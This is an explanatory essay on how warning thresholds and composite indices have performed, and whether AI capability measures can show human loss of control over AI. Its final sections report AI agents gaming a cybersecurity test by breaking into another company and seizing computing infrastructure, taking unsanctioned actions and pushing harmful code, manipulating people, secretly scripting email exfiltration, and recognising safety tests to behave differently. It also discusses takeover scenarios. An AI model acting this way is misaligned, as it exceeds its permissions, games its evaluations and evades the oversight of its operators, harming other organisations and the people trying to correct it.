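In the model runs that Drijfhout and colleagues studied, winter mixing collapsed around the middle of this century in the seas where surface water normally sinks, decades before the circulation shut down. If the models are right, the loss of mixing is the physical event to watch for. Knowing the shutdown date wouldn't be enough to determine whether cutting emissions after the mixing collapsed could still save the circulation.

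## How well thresholds on combined scores have warned of failures

Doctors and bank regulators can test a warning threshold because many patients have deteriorated and many banks have failed. They can record what happens after each crossing and work out how often the warning was right. By contrast, nobody can check a forecast that the Atlantic circulation will collapse around 2050 until about then.

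### Scoring a warning

The *hit rate* of a threshold is the share of losses of control in which the index crossed the threshold beforehand. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe periods in which the index crossed it. When the index crosses the threshold, a minister needs to know what share of such alarms are right, and people often mistake the hit rate for this figure.

Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of losing practical control of its power grid. The grid's index crosses its threshold before 80% of losses, but also in 10% of safe years. With a stricter threshold, it would cross before only 50% of losses and in 2% of safe years. Over 1,000 such years, the two thresholds would perform like this:

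| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 20 | 20 |
| Losses with a warning | 16 | 10 |
| Safe years | 980 | 980 |
| False alarms | 98 | 19.6 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16 / 114 = 14% | 10 / 29.6 = 34% |

In general, if p is the chance of a loss, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Even if an index catches four out of five losses, six out of seven of its alarms can still be false. The alarms are still useful, because the chance of a loss is 14% after an alarm, compared with 2% overall. The stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses half the losses.

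How often a warning is right depends heavily on how common losses are. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the looser threshold would be right two times out of three if the chance of a loss were 20% a year, but less than one time in 60 if it were 0.2%.

A warning also needs enough lead time. Statisticians often compare indices without choosing a threshold by using the *AUC*, the chance that an index is higher before a failure than at a safe time. A perfect index has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the drones with 15% propeller damage, the AUC was 0.76.

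### Aircraft outside their envelopes

Pilots have lost control of airliners and regained it without crashing. According to Bromfield and Landry's *Loss of Control In Flight*, loss of control has been the main category of fatal accident for 55 years. Over roughly the same period, the fatal accident rate for commercial jets fell from 11 per million departures in 1960 to less than 0.3 in 2015.

In *Defining Commercial Transport Loss-of-Control* (2004), James Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA proposed a definition that doesn't wait for the crash. They drew five *envelopes*, each of which is the region of a graph where normal flight stays:

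- the angle at which air meets the wings, against sideslip
- pitch against bank
- airspeed against the load on the structure
- pitch and how fast it is changing, against the pilot's pitch command
- bank and how fast it is changing, against the pilot's roll command

Wilborn and Foster's rule classes an aircraft as out of control if it leaves three or more envelopes, and as a borderline case if it leaves two. They took many of the envelopes' edges from limits engineers already knew, such as the angle at which the stall warning sounds, and checked the rule against data from airliner accidents and incidents.

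The last two envelopes come closest to measuring practical control, because they compare what the pilot commands with what the aircraft does. A pilot isn't steering the aircraft if it keeps rolling left when she turns the wheel right.

Requiring an aircraft to leave three envelopes before counting it as out of control also prevents some false alarms. In 1955, the Boeing test pilot Tex Johnston rolled the prototype of the 707 upside down. The roll took the aircraft far outside the envelope for pitch and bank, but he had control throughout. A rule that treated a single extreme reading as proof of lost control would have wrongly counted the roll as a failure.

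The criterion mostly detects a loss of control rather than predicting one. Researchers have used it to classify recorded flights and simulator runs, which requires no advance warning. In flight, it would give very little. *Learn About the UPRT Pilot Mastery Framework*, a page from the pilot-training company APS, refers to a "critical window" that Wilborn and Foster identified in six typical scenarios, and warns that time to react may be critical. A false-alarm rate from ordinary airline service is hard to find.

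The criterion also did not settle what loss of control means. More than a decade later, Bromfield and Landry were still asking whether it was time to redefine the term. An aircraft can also be inside all five envelopes when it is already too late to save it, for instance if it is flying straight and level towards a mountain it is too close to avoid. Control engineers have therefore tried to calculate an envelope's viability kernel, the set of states from which a pilot can still save the aircraft, but this requires a good model of the aircraft.

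### Points on a hospital chart

Doctors have far more failures to learn from. Nurses in most English hospitals use a points system called the National Early Warning Score 2, or NEWS2, to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) assigns 0 to 3 points for each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. It adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

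A total of 5 is the main threshold for an urgent response, and a total of 7 calls for a team with critical care skills. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) adds a separate trigger, a score of 3 on any single sign. Take two patients whose other signs are normal:

- Anna breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), has a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point). Her total is 5.
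- Ben has a systolic blood pressure of 88 (3 points). His total is only 3, which by itself would count as low risk.

None of Anna's signs is extreme, but her total shows that several things are going wrong together. Ben has one dangerous sign, but his normal signs keep his total low, an effect called compensation. The separate trigger is meant to catch patients like him.

The College's working group adapted NEWS from an earlier score, which researchers had built from about 199,000 sets of readings taken during some 35,600 hospital admissions. When researchers tested the original version of NEWS on those records, it had an AUC of about 0.87 for predicting death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. That is a strong result, but the same records had been used to build the earlier score.

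Ben's trigger, a 3 on any one sign, did less well. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015) compared patients who reached the total of 5 with patients who had a lower total but a 3 on one sign. The second group was at lower risk. Calling a doctor for every such patient would have raised doctors' workload by about 40% and detected only about 3% more of the bad outcomes. The College kept the trigger in 2017 but with a milder response than for a total of 5, which seems a reasonable compromise.

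NEWS2 also looks weaker when we consider which deaths it predicts. Some dying patients have agreed with their doctors not to be resuscitated. They tend to score high, and their deaths count as correct predictions even though no alarm could have prevented them. Later work found that among patients whom staff would resuscitate, bad outcomes were rare, alerts were common, and the current thresholds missed many patients who deteriorated. The score had an AUC of 0.85 when researchers used all of a patient's readings, but only 0.78 on a narrower set.

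A score can be good at predicting failures that nobody can prevent but less good at predicting preventable ones, which are the important ones for measuring control.

Even so, hospitals can find and correct such weaknesses quickly. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets nurses' checks at least every 12 hours for a patient with a total of 0 and at least every hour for a total of 5 or more. A mistaken score may last only until the next check, and the hospital usually knows by the following day what happened to the patient. A large hospital can test its threshold thousands of times in a month.

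### Credit and banking crises

Banking crises are much rarer, and the danger builds up over years. The *credit-to-GDP gap* measures whether borrowing has grown unusually fast compared with the economy:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − long-term trend of the same ratio

Credit here means the debts of households and of firms outside the financial sector. The index is very simple, with only two inputs and a trend, but few economic indices have been tested as thoroughly.

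Basel III, the set of international banking rules that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, uses the gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold during a boom. They can then draw on that capital in a crisis. The guide starts at a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum at 10:

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The percentage is a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets. In the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis reached Britain, British credit stood at 150.3% of GDP against a trend of 136.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points and well into the range for maximum capital. The gap had first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years earlier.

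Regulators wanted that lead time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains that banks get a year to raise the capital, so the gap should cross its lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. It should also stay below that threshold in normal times. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises.

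Its table covers 24 of these crises. In 19 cases, including all nine that the committee classed as very severe, the gap averaged more than 2 in the year before the crisis. In Ireland, it averaged 53. The clearest misses were Germany in 2007, with an average gap of −11, and Japan in 2008, with −6. The committee attributed both to international exposures, which a measure of domestic borrowing can't show. Germany also had a false signal in the late 1990s, although its banks came under severe strain soon afterwards.

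The record looks better than it should because the committee chose the thresholds using these same crises. The results also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In a wider test on 36 crises, a threshold of 2 caught 89% of them within three years but gave a false signal in 38% of the quarters that no crisis followed. A threshold of 10 caught 67%, with false signals in 11% of those quarters.

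According to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014), a country has a crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, so roughly one calendar quarter in seven or eight falls within the three years before a crisis. Given this base rate and the figures above, about one in four signals would be right at the threshold of 2, and about half at the threshold of 10. These shares are slightly too high, because a crisis counts as caught even if the gap was above the threshold for only part of the three years.

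That is good for an economic forecast. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared the gap with five other indicators in 26 countries and found it the best single indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt did better. Some combinations, such as the gap with property or share prices, beat the gap alone. The committee still adopted a single measure because many countries lacked the other data and a simple guide is easier to explain.

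Critics have found several faults with it:

- The gap can rise because GDP falls. Britain's reached 23.8 in early 2009, after the crisis had struck and while the economy was shrinking.
- A long boom raises the trend, so the gap can shrink while debts stay dangerously high.
- The trend depends on when the data begin. In real data, it can take 20 years for the effect of a different starting date to disappear completely.
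- The statistical filter that produces the trend can create patterns that aren't in the economy. Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, including Drehmann, later accepted this, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, which adds that the proposed fixes have problems of their own.

Whether a threshold counts as having warned of a crisis may depend on how credit is measured. In the committee's 2010 table, the Dutch gap averaged about 10 or more in each of the five years before the crisis of 2008, which makes it a clear success. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that it signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, so the warning had ended four years before the crisis. The results probably differ because the committee counted loans from banks and similar institutions, while the later article preferred a broader measure of credit. Someone choosing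 between the two measures after the crisis could pick the one that worked.

Defenders reply, fairly, that the gap was meant to inform judgement, not replace it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also point out that few of these faults show up as worse forecasts. For example, recalculating the trend with later data gives a smoother history but doesn't improve warnings more than a year ahead. Most countries have had two crises or fewer, so a national regulator can't easily show whether the gap works at home. Even if an index caught both of a country's two crises, its true hit rate could be as low as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

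Giese, Andersen and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for Britain, where the gap had given early signals of past trouble. They warned that this "does not guarantee future signalling success".

The guide's first big test after 2010 was the COVID-19 pandemic. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025) reports that by the start of the pandemic, some 85 jurisdictions had a framework for the extra capital, but only 17 of them had required any. In many countries, the boom before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that the gap stayed negative for years. The gap wasn't designed to predict a pandemic, so this wasn't strictly a missed warning. But regulators needed the capital, and most of them didn't have it because they had waited for the signal.

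Many regulators have since stopped waiting for signs of excessive credit growth before requiring banks to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that require some extra capital even in normal times or plan to, with targets from 0.5% to 2%. Hong Kong changed its law so that it can require the extra capital without excessive credit growth. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* summarises a report by European authorities that suggests making the credit-to-GDP gap less prominent in European rules.

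If the policy works, the gap's record as a warning may get worse. Banks with more capital might survive a credit boom that would once have ruined them, and crossing the threshold would then look like a false alarm. The economist Charles Goodhart argued that a measure can stop being informative once policy depends on it, and this problem, known as Goodhart's law, affects any index that people act on.

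### Food prices and unrest

The food-price threshold drew wider attention on much thinner evidence. *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa* (Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam, 2011) compared the dates of reported riots with the Food Price Index of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, a weighted average of world prices for cereals, vegetable oils, dairy products, meat and sugar. Riots clustered around the index's two peaks, in 2008 and early 2011. More than 60 food riots broke out in 30 countries in 2008, and the 2011 peak coincided with the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt.

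Lagi and colleagues set the threshold at 210. They proposed that people tolerate bad governments as long as they can eat, but once people can't afford food, they have nothing to lose and any incident can set off an uprising. Lagi and colleagues also had one real success, a report they sent to the US government on 13 December 2010 that warned of unrest caused by food prices. Four days later, the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, and the protests began.

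Their statistics are less convincing. They calculate a probability of less than one in ten million that so many riots would occur above the price threshold by chance. But they chose the threshold after seeing where the riots were, and the calculation treats every riot as independent, although riots spread from one town or country to the next. When they count the whole Arab Spring as one event, the probability rises to just under 6%, roughly the share of the time since 1990 that prices had been so high.

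They also explain case by case the five deadly riots that happened when prices were below the threshold. They attribute three to local causes, such as floods in India, and call the other two early events. These explanations may be right, but they might also have found local causes for the riots above the threshold if they had examined those as closely.

They forecast that the underlying trend in prices would reach 210 in July 2012, or in 2013 after allowing for inflation, and that unrest would then persist and grow. Prices did average about 210 in both years. The same group linked these prices to several conflicts, including violent mining strikes in South Africa (*South African Riots*, 2013) and fighting in Yemen (*Conflict in Yemen*, 2012). In 2013, Egypt's army overthrew its president, and huge protests broke out in Turkey over an Istanbul park and in Brazil over bus fares. But no new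 wave of revolutions followed on the scale of 2011. Workers whose food costs more will usually ask for higher wages, so almost any strike in those years could be counted as support for the forecast.

Prices then fell well below the threshold, but unrest didn't decline. In 2019, when food was cheap on world markets, mass protests took place in Chile, Hong Kong, Lebanon, Iraq and Sudan. Sudan's protests had begun with a rise in the price of bread, but the price rose because the government cut its subsidy, which a world index doesn't measure.

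The next big test came after the pandemic. On the Food and Agriculture Organization's current scale, the old threshold of 210 is about 120. Its index passed that level in 2021, reached a record of about 160 in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and averaged more than 120 in each of the next two years. Thousands of protests over food and fuel followed, and Sri Lanka's president fled the country in July 2022, but most governments survived, including many that import much of their food. Inflation explains part of this, since a reading of 120 meant lower real food prices in 2022 than in 2011. But a threshold is of little use for predicting when trouble will come if the index stays above it for several years.

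Later research supported a link between food prices and unrest more strongly than it supported a single price threshold. The economist Marc Bellemare found in 2015 that higher world food prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard studied cities in Africa and Asia and found that the effect depended on the type of government: democracies were more prone to protests when prices rose. If so, a single global threshold would be wrong for most countries. Leila Demarest objected that much of this literature relies on newspapers to decide what counts as a food riot and neglects local politics.

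Governments can also keep high world food prices from leading to riots. Lagi and colleagues note that some countries controlled food prices in 2011 because they remembered the riots of 2008. High world prices are dangerous mainly where a government can't or won't shield people from them, so what a government can still do matters as much as the index.

### What a civilisation-wide index could copy

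NEWS2 and the credit gap have the best records of the four. Both are based on many past failures and a mechanism that experts largely understand, whereas the food threshold is based on two price peaks. Hospitals also learn sooner when they were wrong, while a bank regulator may wait 20 years for the next crisis.

The makers of an index for a whole civilisation could copy some of this. They know parts of the mechanism, for example that a blackout soon stops payments and water pumps. They could get fast feedback on single systems by running monthly drills. They could also add a trigger for each component, so that losing the ability to restart the grid would raise an alarm whatever the total score. Such triggers have a discouraging record in hospitals and airliners, but a patient with one bad sign often recovers, while a country that can't restart its grid has lost something vital. Whether a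 trigger is worth having depends on how much harm the loss of that component can do by itself.

A civilisation-wide index can't be tested against past failures, because there are no past cases of the loss it is meant to detect. Even if the chance of such a loss were 2% a year, it would take about 1,000 years to observe 20 of them. If the index had detected 16 of those 20, its true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

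Years without a loss do provide some information about false alarms. If an index has never crossed its threshold in 80 years, and people had control throughout, its false-alarm rate is probably below 4% a year. But its hit rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the share of its alarms that are right is also unknown. Over those years, any threshold above the highest value the index reached would have a perfect record, with no false alarms and no misses. The makers could set it just above that value or at ten times that value, and the record would give no reason to prefer either.

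Using cases from individual countries would help more. With 200 countries and a 2% chance of a loss in each a year, 20 cases would accumulate in about five years, if somebody recorded them. These cases wouldn't be independent, though. Of the 24 banking crises in the Basel Committee's table, nine began in 2007 or 2008 and were largely parts of one event. A threshold that suits countries might also be too lenient for the world, because a country that loses control of its banks can often borrow money and expertise from abroad, and the world as a whole can't.

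The index's makers could also deliberately create small losses of control. During an exercise, a grid company could secretly lock some operators out of their controls, or feed them false readings, and see whether the index moved. Enough of these exercises would give a hit rate, though only for the kinds of loss that were staged. If the index didn't move when half the control room was locked out, there would be little reason to trust it to detect a larger loss.

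## What measures of AI progress say about human control

A grid company would have to stage small losses of control to test an index, but AI developers had several real ones in 2026, when AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. These incidents can be used to test the measures that people already use to track AI progress. A measure of control should worsen when people lose control and recover when they regain it.

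The best-known candidates for a single index are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and IMD's AI Safety Clock. Their makers built them to track what AI can do, how much work people hand over to it, or how worried experts are, not to show whether people have lost practical control of critical systems.

### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models by giving them tasks that people have also done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of its hundred or more software tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

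P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

If k is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 16 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for that long. People who run critical systems care most about rare failures, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

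The measure also has a ceiling. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates were already imprecise before then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the range covers more than a year of progress. This estimate could not have shown whether the model had passed a danger threshold of 40 hours.

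In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new test suite has longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

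Ordinary work also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, far below METR's figures, although the tasks are different. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the charts badly overstate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, which favours tidy tasks. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs.

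### One score for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is an aggregate index in the full sense. It combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each depends on one number for the model's ability and one for the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, which lets it compare models that never took the same test.

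Epoch set its index's scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and Epoch marks no value as dangerous. Strong results in mathematics can also make up for weak ones elsewhere.

The index is more useful for measuring the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

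METR used Anthropic's own version of the index during 11 weeks inside the company, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's final estimate was about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but it said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

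Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

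Faster progress affects control because it leaves less time to respond. Suppose a safety team needs nine months to prepare for an ability that models would acquire in twelve months at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace, models acquire the ability after about 9.2 months, and the team is ready with a week to spare. At twice the pace, the team is three months late, and at three times the pace, five months late. METR's range of uncertainty therefore covers both keeping and losing control. The outcome also depends on how long the team needs to prepare, which the index doesn't include.

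Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Cotra's reading of METR's results, that the company seems to have crossed this threshold already. If she is right, research has sped up a great deal, but crossing the threshold doesn't show whether Anthropic's managers could still slow it down.

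### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring the relationship between people and AI. It gives the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". Anthropic put the figure at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so Claude was judging how much of the work it had led. People also still supervised the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and seldom through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A research director who lets a deputy lead a quarter of the projects still controls them if she reads the results and can overrule the deputy. The 26% figure doesn't measure whether people have that kind of oversight of Claude.

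Staff estimates aren't a reliable alternative. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

OpenAI's November update includes a survey of what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The survey is more useful for judging control, though OpenAI presents it as a sign of how much researchers value the tools. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are a rough measure of how much researchers depend on the agents. A manager who wants to switch off a misbehaving agent has to accept a loss that her own researchers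 compare to losing 40% of their team.

### A clock for uncontrolled AI

The Swiss business school IMD runs an AI Safety Clock, on which midnight represents the point where uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do serious harm. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes three dimensions: how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, and how far it can affect the physical world. The school's researchers also consider regulation, and they combine expert judgement with an in-house dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

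The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had reached 20 minutes a year later (IMD, 2025). In March 2026, IMD moved it to 18 minutes because of the ordinary use of AI agents in business and the use of AI in infrastructure and weapons (IMD, 2026). It was still at 18 minutes in early September.

IMD's clock is the only one of the four measures that gives explicit weight to what governments and companies do to restrain AI. But it mostly considers laws, guidelines and company policies, which give people formal authority, and IMD warns that legally required human oversight can fail through error or over-reliance on the machine. Outsiders can't work out how many minutes a new law would move the clock, because IMD doesn't publish a formula. IMD says it isn't trying to predict uncontrolled AI, so the clock is best read as a summary of expert concern.

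### Equal scores, unequal control

Two hypothetical power companies use the same AI model to manage their networks. At the first, the model proposes each change and an engineer approves it. The company runs the network without the model one day a month, and its engineers can take over in ten minutes. At the second, the model makes the changes itself. The company dismissed most of its control-room engineers last year, and the rest would need two days to take over.

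Both companies have a model with the same time horizon and the same Epoch score, and the AI Safety Clock shows the same time for both. They might also report that AI leads the same share of their work. But if a fault leaves half an hour to act, only people at the first company have practical control. This is because the companies differ in oversight, dependence and the ability to reverse course, none of which is a property of the model alone.

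Low capability scores are still useful because they can rule out losses of control that require abilities a model lacks. For example, a model that can't do a ten-minute computing task won't outwit a bank's security team for a month. A high score, however, can't show that people have lost control. Ruling out dangers also becomes harder once a model reaches the top of the test, because nobody can then confirm that its abilities are still below a dangerous level.

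METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies together pose a serious near-term risk of losing control. Capability tests would be one source of evidence, alongside real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the companies.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

A much older aggregate might seem to avoid the problems of tests and self-ratings. If AI were about to transform the world, economic output should show it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that output may barely move before people lose their chance to reduce the risk. The argument has four premises:

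1. For planning, the date that matters is the point of no return.
2. Faster growth would be an effect of AI's abilities, and would follow them after some delay.
3. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of its abilities, perhaps different ones, after a delay of its own.
4. Nothing guarantees that the two sets of abilities arrive together or that the two delays match.

It follows that growth is a noisy and possibly late sign of the point of no return. The two dates are

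faster growth = date AI can cause it + time to spread through the economy

point of no return = date AI can cause it + time to take effect

Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030, but companies need five years to design products and build factories, so growth rises in 2035. If AI becomes able to win political power in 2032 and needs one year to do it, the point of no return is 2033, two years before the economic figures change.

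Most of Kokotajlo's essay supports the fourth premise with scenarios. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but might be worth the price to a political faction. Governments might keep their best AI secret. An AI system might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who object to it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that governments may stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, in which case AI could become very capable without making everybody rich.

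Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic replied that growth was already rising by 1700 and that figures for single countries are more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, but thought most of his argument still held.

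The AI researcher Paul Christiano wasn't persuaded either. He had proposed calling AI's rise slow if world output doubled over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in one year. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because developers can release AI products much faster than manufacturers could release older technologies. In the example above, if AI spread through the economy in one year instead of five, growth would rise in 2031, giving two years' warning.

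That is a good reply to the fourth premise, and the argument then depends on how fast AI spreads. Another reader pointed to research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on steam engines, electricity and computers. Businesses had to reorganise to use such technologies, which could lower output before raising it.

Evidence from late 2026 supports both sides. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, so AI tools can spread very quickly. But they spread fastest in AI companies, which are a tiny part of the economy. If AI doubled the output of firms that make up 0.1% of the world economy, total output would rise by only 0.1%, too little to distinguish from routine revisions to the statistics.

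The speed-up that METR measured was also hard to see from outside. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had hardly accelerated. The results looked different only when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. Kokotajlo's premises about delay therefore look sound when applied to capability. His conclusion about the point of no return remains untested, because nobody can show that one has passed.

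In November 2026, Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. He may still expect economic growth to jump first. But statistical agencies publish output figures quarterly, some weeks late, so they would have only one or two readings in those six months.

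One way to remove the delay is to measure what AI *could* do for the economy. Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, tracks the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, that AI could readily automate. This measure could rise years before output did. But it still measures capability, so it would be the same for the two power companies.

### Testing the measures on the incidents of 2026

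The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI noticed only six days after the intrusion had ended. Hindustan Times quotes Stuart Russell as saying that they also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI later contained them. Tang (2026) notes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that agents had cheated before, according to the incident report, and that the matter came to light only when they harmed another company.

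The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a milder case. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of one evaluation. One agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm. The response was quick, but the hour doesn't include the time before staff noticed the problem.

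The measures would probably not have shown these losses. The models that broke into Hugging Face had the same Epoch score and time horizons on 10 July, on 12 July during the intrusion, and after OpenAI had contained them. The AI Safety Clock had last moved in March. Anthropic's index covers a different company, but a similar index at OpenAI would have measured how much research its agents led that month, which the break-in would not necessarily have changed.

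A count of incidents does better, because it rose at about the right time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But that is about 339 incidents, and the Hugging Face intrusion, if it was counted, added 0.3% to the total. A count gives the same weight to an agent that deletes a file as to a swarm that breaks into another company. It can also rise because more people use agents or because journalists report more of what agents do.

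The UK institute's result could be part of a control index. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of its runs, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rate doesn't describe normal use. The result also depends on the model. In its August findings on models that tried to manipulate people to get results, the institute recorded 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts aren't rates, and one model may have had more runs.

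Smaller cases continued through the autumn. In October, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and said the effects were minimal. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. A count of harms would leave out the email case, though it's the kind of near miss that safety engineers try hard to record.

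Tests of behaviour may also become less trustworthy. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, the share of test runs with unsanctioned actions could fall even if the models behaved no better in ordinary use. The same page reported the UK institute's warning that methods for monitoring AI are advancing too slowly. In May, the institute had interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode.

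### How close is a general loss of control?

According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that current systems show early signs of the abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. The report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

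The two positions are closer than they sound. The Report counts only losses that are extremely costly or impossible to reverse, while Russell's main example is one that OpenAI reversed. The Report also came out in February, before the summer's incidents. Russell goes further by expecting similar events outside computing, for instance in financial markets.

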